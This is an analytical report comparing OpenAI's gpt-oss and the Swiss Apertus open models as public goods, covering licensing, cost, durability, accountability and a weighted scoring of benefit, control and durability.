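The AI Accountability Lab surprisingly gave a closed OpenAI model a higher mark for transparency than Apertus. The marks apply to the summaries, however, and anyone who finds the Apertus summary inadequate can examine the data. That takes time and skill, so the omission from the summary still matters to a website owner who only wants to know whether a crawler copied their pages.

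### The two results side by side

| Item | gpt-oss | Apertus | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use rights** | Apache 2.0, but no training data | Apache 2.0 with data, code and recipes; login required | Apertus for study, gpt-oss for ease |
| **Cost of use** | One 80 GB chip, or a 16 GB laptop for the small model | 140 GB for the large model at full precision | gpt-oss |
| **Lag** | Four to six months behind OpenAI's own models at release; far more now | Perhaps two years behind the best American models at release | gpt-oss at release |
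| **Measured gain** | 106 million downloads, little evidence of results | Six million downloads, a few well-described uses | gpt-oss on scale |
| **Return** | Reputation and support for other products | Local skills and independence | Neither ties users down |
| **Control** | Users control their copies | Users can also study and rebuild the model; public bodies decide what comes next | Apertus |
| **Reason for withholding** | Strong for Astra, weak for o3 | No stronger model on sale | Apertus, though OpenAI published better risk tests |
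| **Durability** | No successor after 16 months | One major update, another planned, funding to 2028 | Apertus |
| **Accountability** | Outside reviewers could advise | Outsiders can check the data; a public board oversees the universities | Apertus |

Olmo, a family of models from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shares features with both. Like the Swiss team, Ai2 publishes its training code and information about its data. Ai2 has no shareholders and isn't part of a public body, so its board and funders decide how long the work continues. Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million downloads of Ai2's models from August 2025 to late March 2026, more than Apertus had in over a year but far fewer than gpt-oss had.

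### The verdicts

The gpt-oss file is a valuable public good. Anyone can copy it, almost anyone may use it, and a small organisation can afford to run it. The missing training data limits what researchers can learn from it but doesn't prevent everyday use. Its value is falling as newer open models appear, though more slowly for simple jobs.

OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models carefully, asked outsiders for advice and released the models under a generous licence. But its arrangement is not a public-interest structure, because the company didn't have to do any of this and nobody outside it can make it publish another model.

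The Apertus file is also a public good. It is better than gpt-oss for research and some translation work, and weaker for most other tasks. Most people don't choose it, which a supporter of gpt-oss could fairly say limits how much good it can do the public, but much of the benefit of a fully open model reaches people who never run it, through what researchers learn from the data and recipes. Download counts don't capture that benefit, and so far nobody has quantified it.

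The Swiss arrangement comes close to a public-interest structure. Public bodies pay for most of it, the team publishes what outsiders need to check the work, and the people in charge answer to a board that the government appoints. It falls short because the team has promised new versions but isn't obliged to produce them, and because users have no formal say.

All four verdicts rest on incomplete evidence:

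| Verdict | Missing evidence | Finding that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **The gpt-oss file is a valuable public good** | What its users did before, and what they would use without it | Most downloads were automatic, and most real users already had an equally good and cheap model |
| **OpenAI's arrangement is not a public-interest structure** | Any private commitment to publish a successor | A binding promise of further open models that someone outside OpenAI can enforce |
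| **The Apertus file is a valuable public good** | The promised technical report, independent tests and a count of regular users | Other researchers can't reproduce the main training steps, and another open model translates as well on the same machines |
| **The Swiss arrangement is close to a public-interest structure** | The full budget, the partners' rights and any plan for after 2028 | A partner can restrict later versions, or the leaders can close the project without answering to anyone |

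Another release from OpenAI would improve its record on durability by showing that gpt-oss was not a one-off. It would not be enough to change the second verdict, because a company can release models repeatedly without being obliged to.

### How the weights change the choice

Anyone choosing between the two models must decide which qualities matter most. Suppose an assessor scores each model from 0 to 4 on present benefit, control and durability. gpt-oss gets 4 for benefit because so many people use it, but only 1 each for control and durability. Apertus gets 1 for benefit, 3 for control and 2 for durability. If all three qualities count equally, both models average 2. The table below gives one quality half the weight and the other two a quarter each.

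| Quality that counts for half | gpt-oss | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| **Present benefit** | **2.50** | 1.75 |
| **Control** | 1.75 | **2.25** |
| **Durability** | 1.75 | **2.00** |

A charity that needs help with English letters this month should care most about present benefit, and gpt-oss suits it better because the model is cheaper to run and more capable at most tasks. For an office that translates between Switzerland's national languages, Apertus may offer more benefit as well as more control.

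Control matters more to a government worried about relying on foreign companies, or to a university that wants to learn how models work. James Landay, quoted by Stanford HAI, argues that universities are well placed to build such models because they can commit to work that lasts longer than a product cycle and has no obvious way to make money. Apertus is a good example, and building it also trained people who could build the next model. A government that wants control over frontier systems would get little from either release.

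The result for durability is the least secure. If the Swiss funding looked unlikely to continue after 2028, the assessor might lower Apertus's durability mark from 2 to 1, and its total in the last row would fall to 1.50, below gpt-oss. If OpenAI published a strong successor and gpt-oss's durability mark rose to 2, gpt-oss would lead by 2.25 to 2.00 even if the Swiss funding continued. An assessor who cares most about durability should therefore reassess both models after January 2027, when the next Apertus weights are due, and before the ETH Board decides what to fund after 2028.

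The marks are judgements, and a different assessor could reasonably give Apertus 2 for present benefit. Apertus would then lead if all three qualities counted equally, though gpt-oss would still lead if benefit counted for half. Users also don't have to choose only one model. A canton can run gpt-oss for routine drafting in English, use Apertus for translations, and support public funding for the next version of Apertus, since downloading OpenAI's model doesn't commit the canton to relying on OpenAI for future models.
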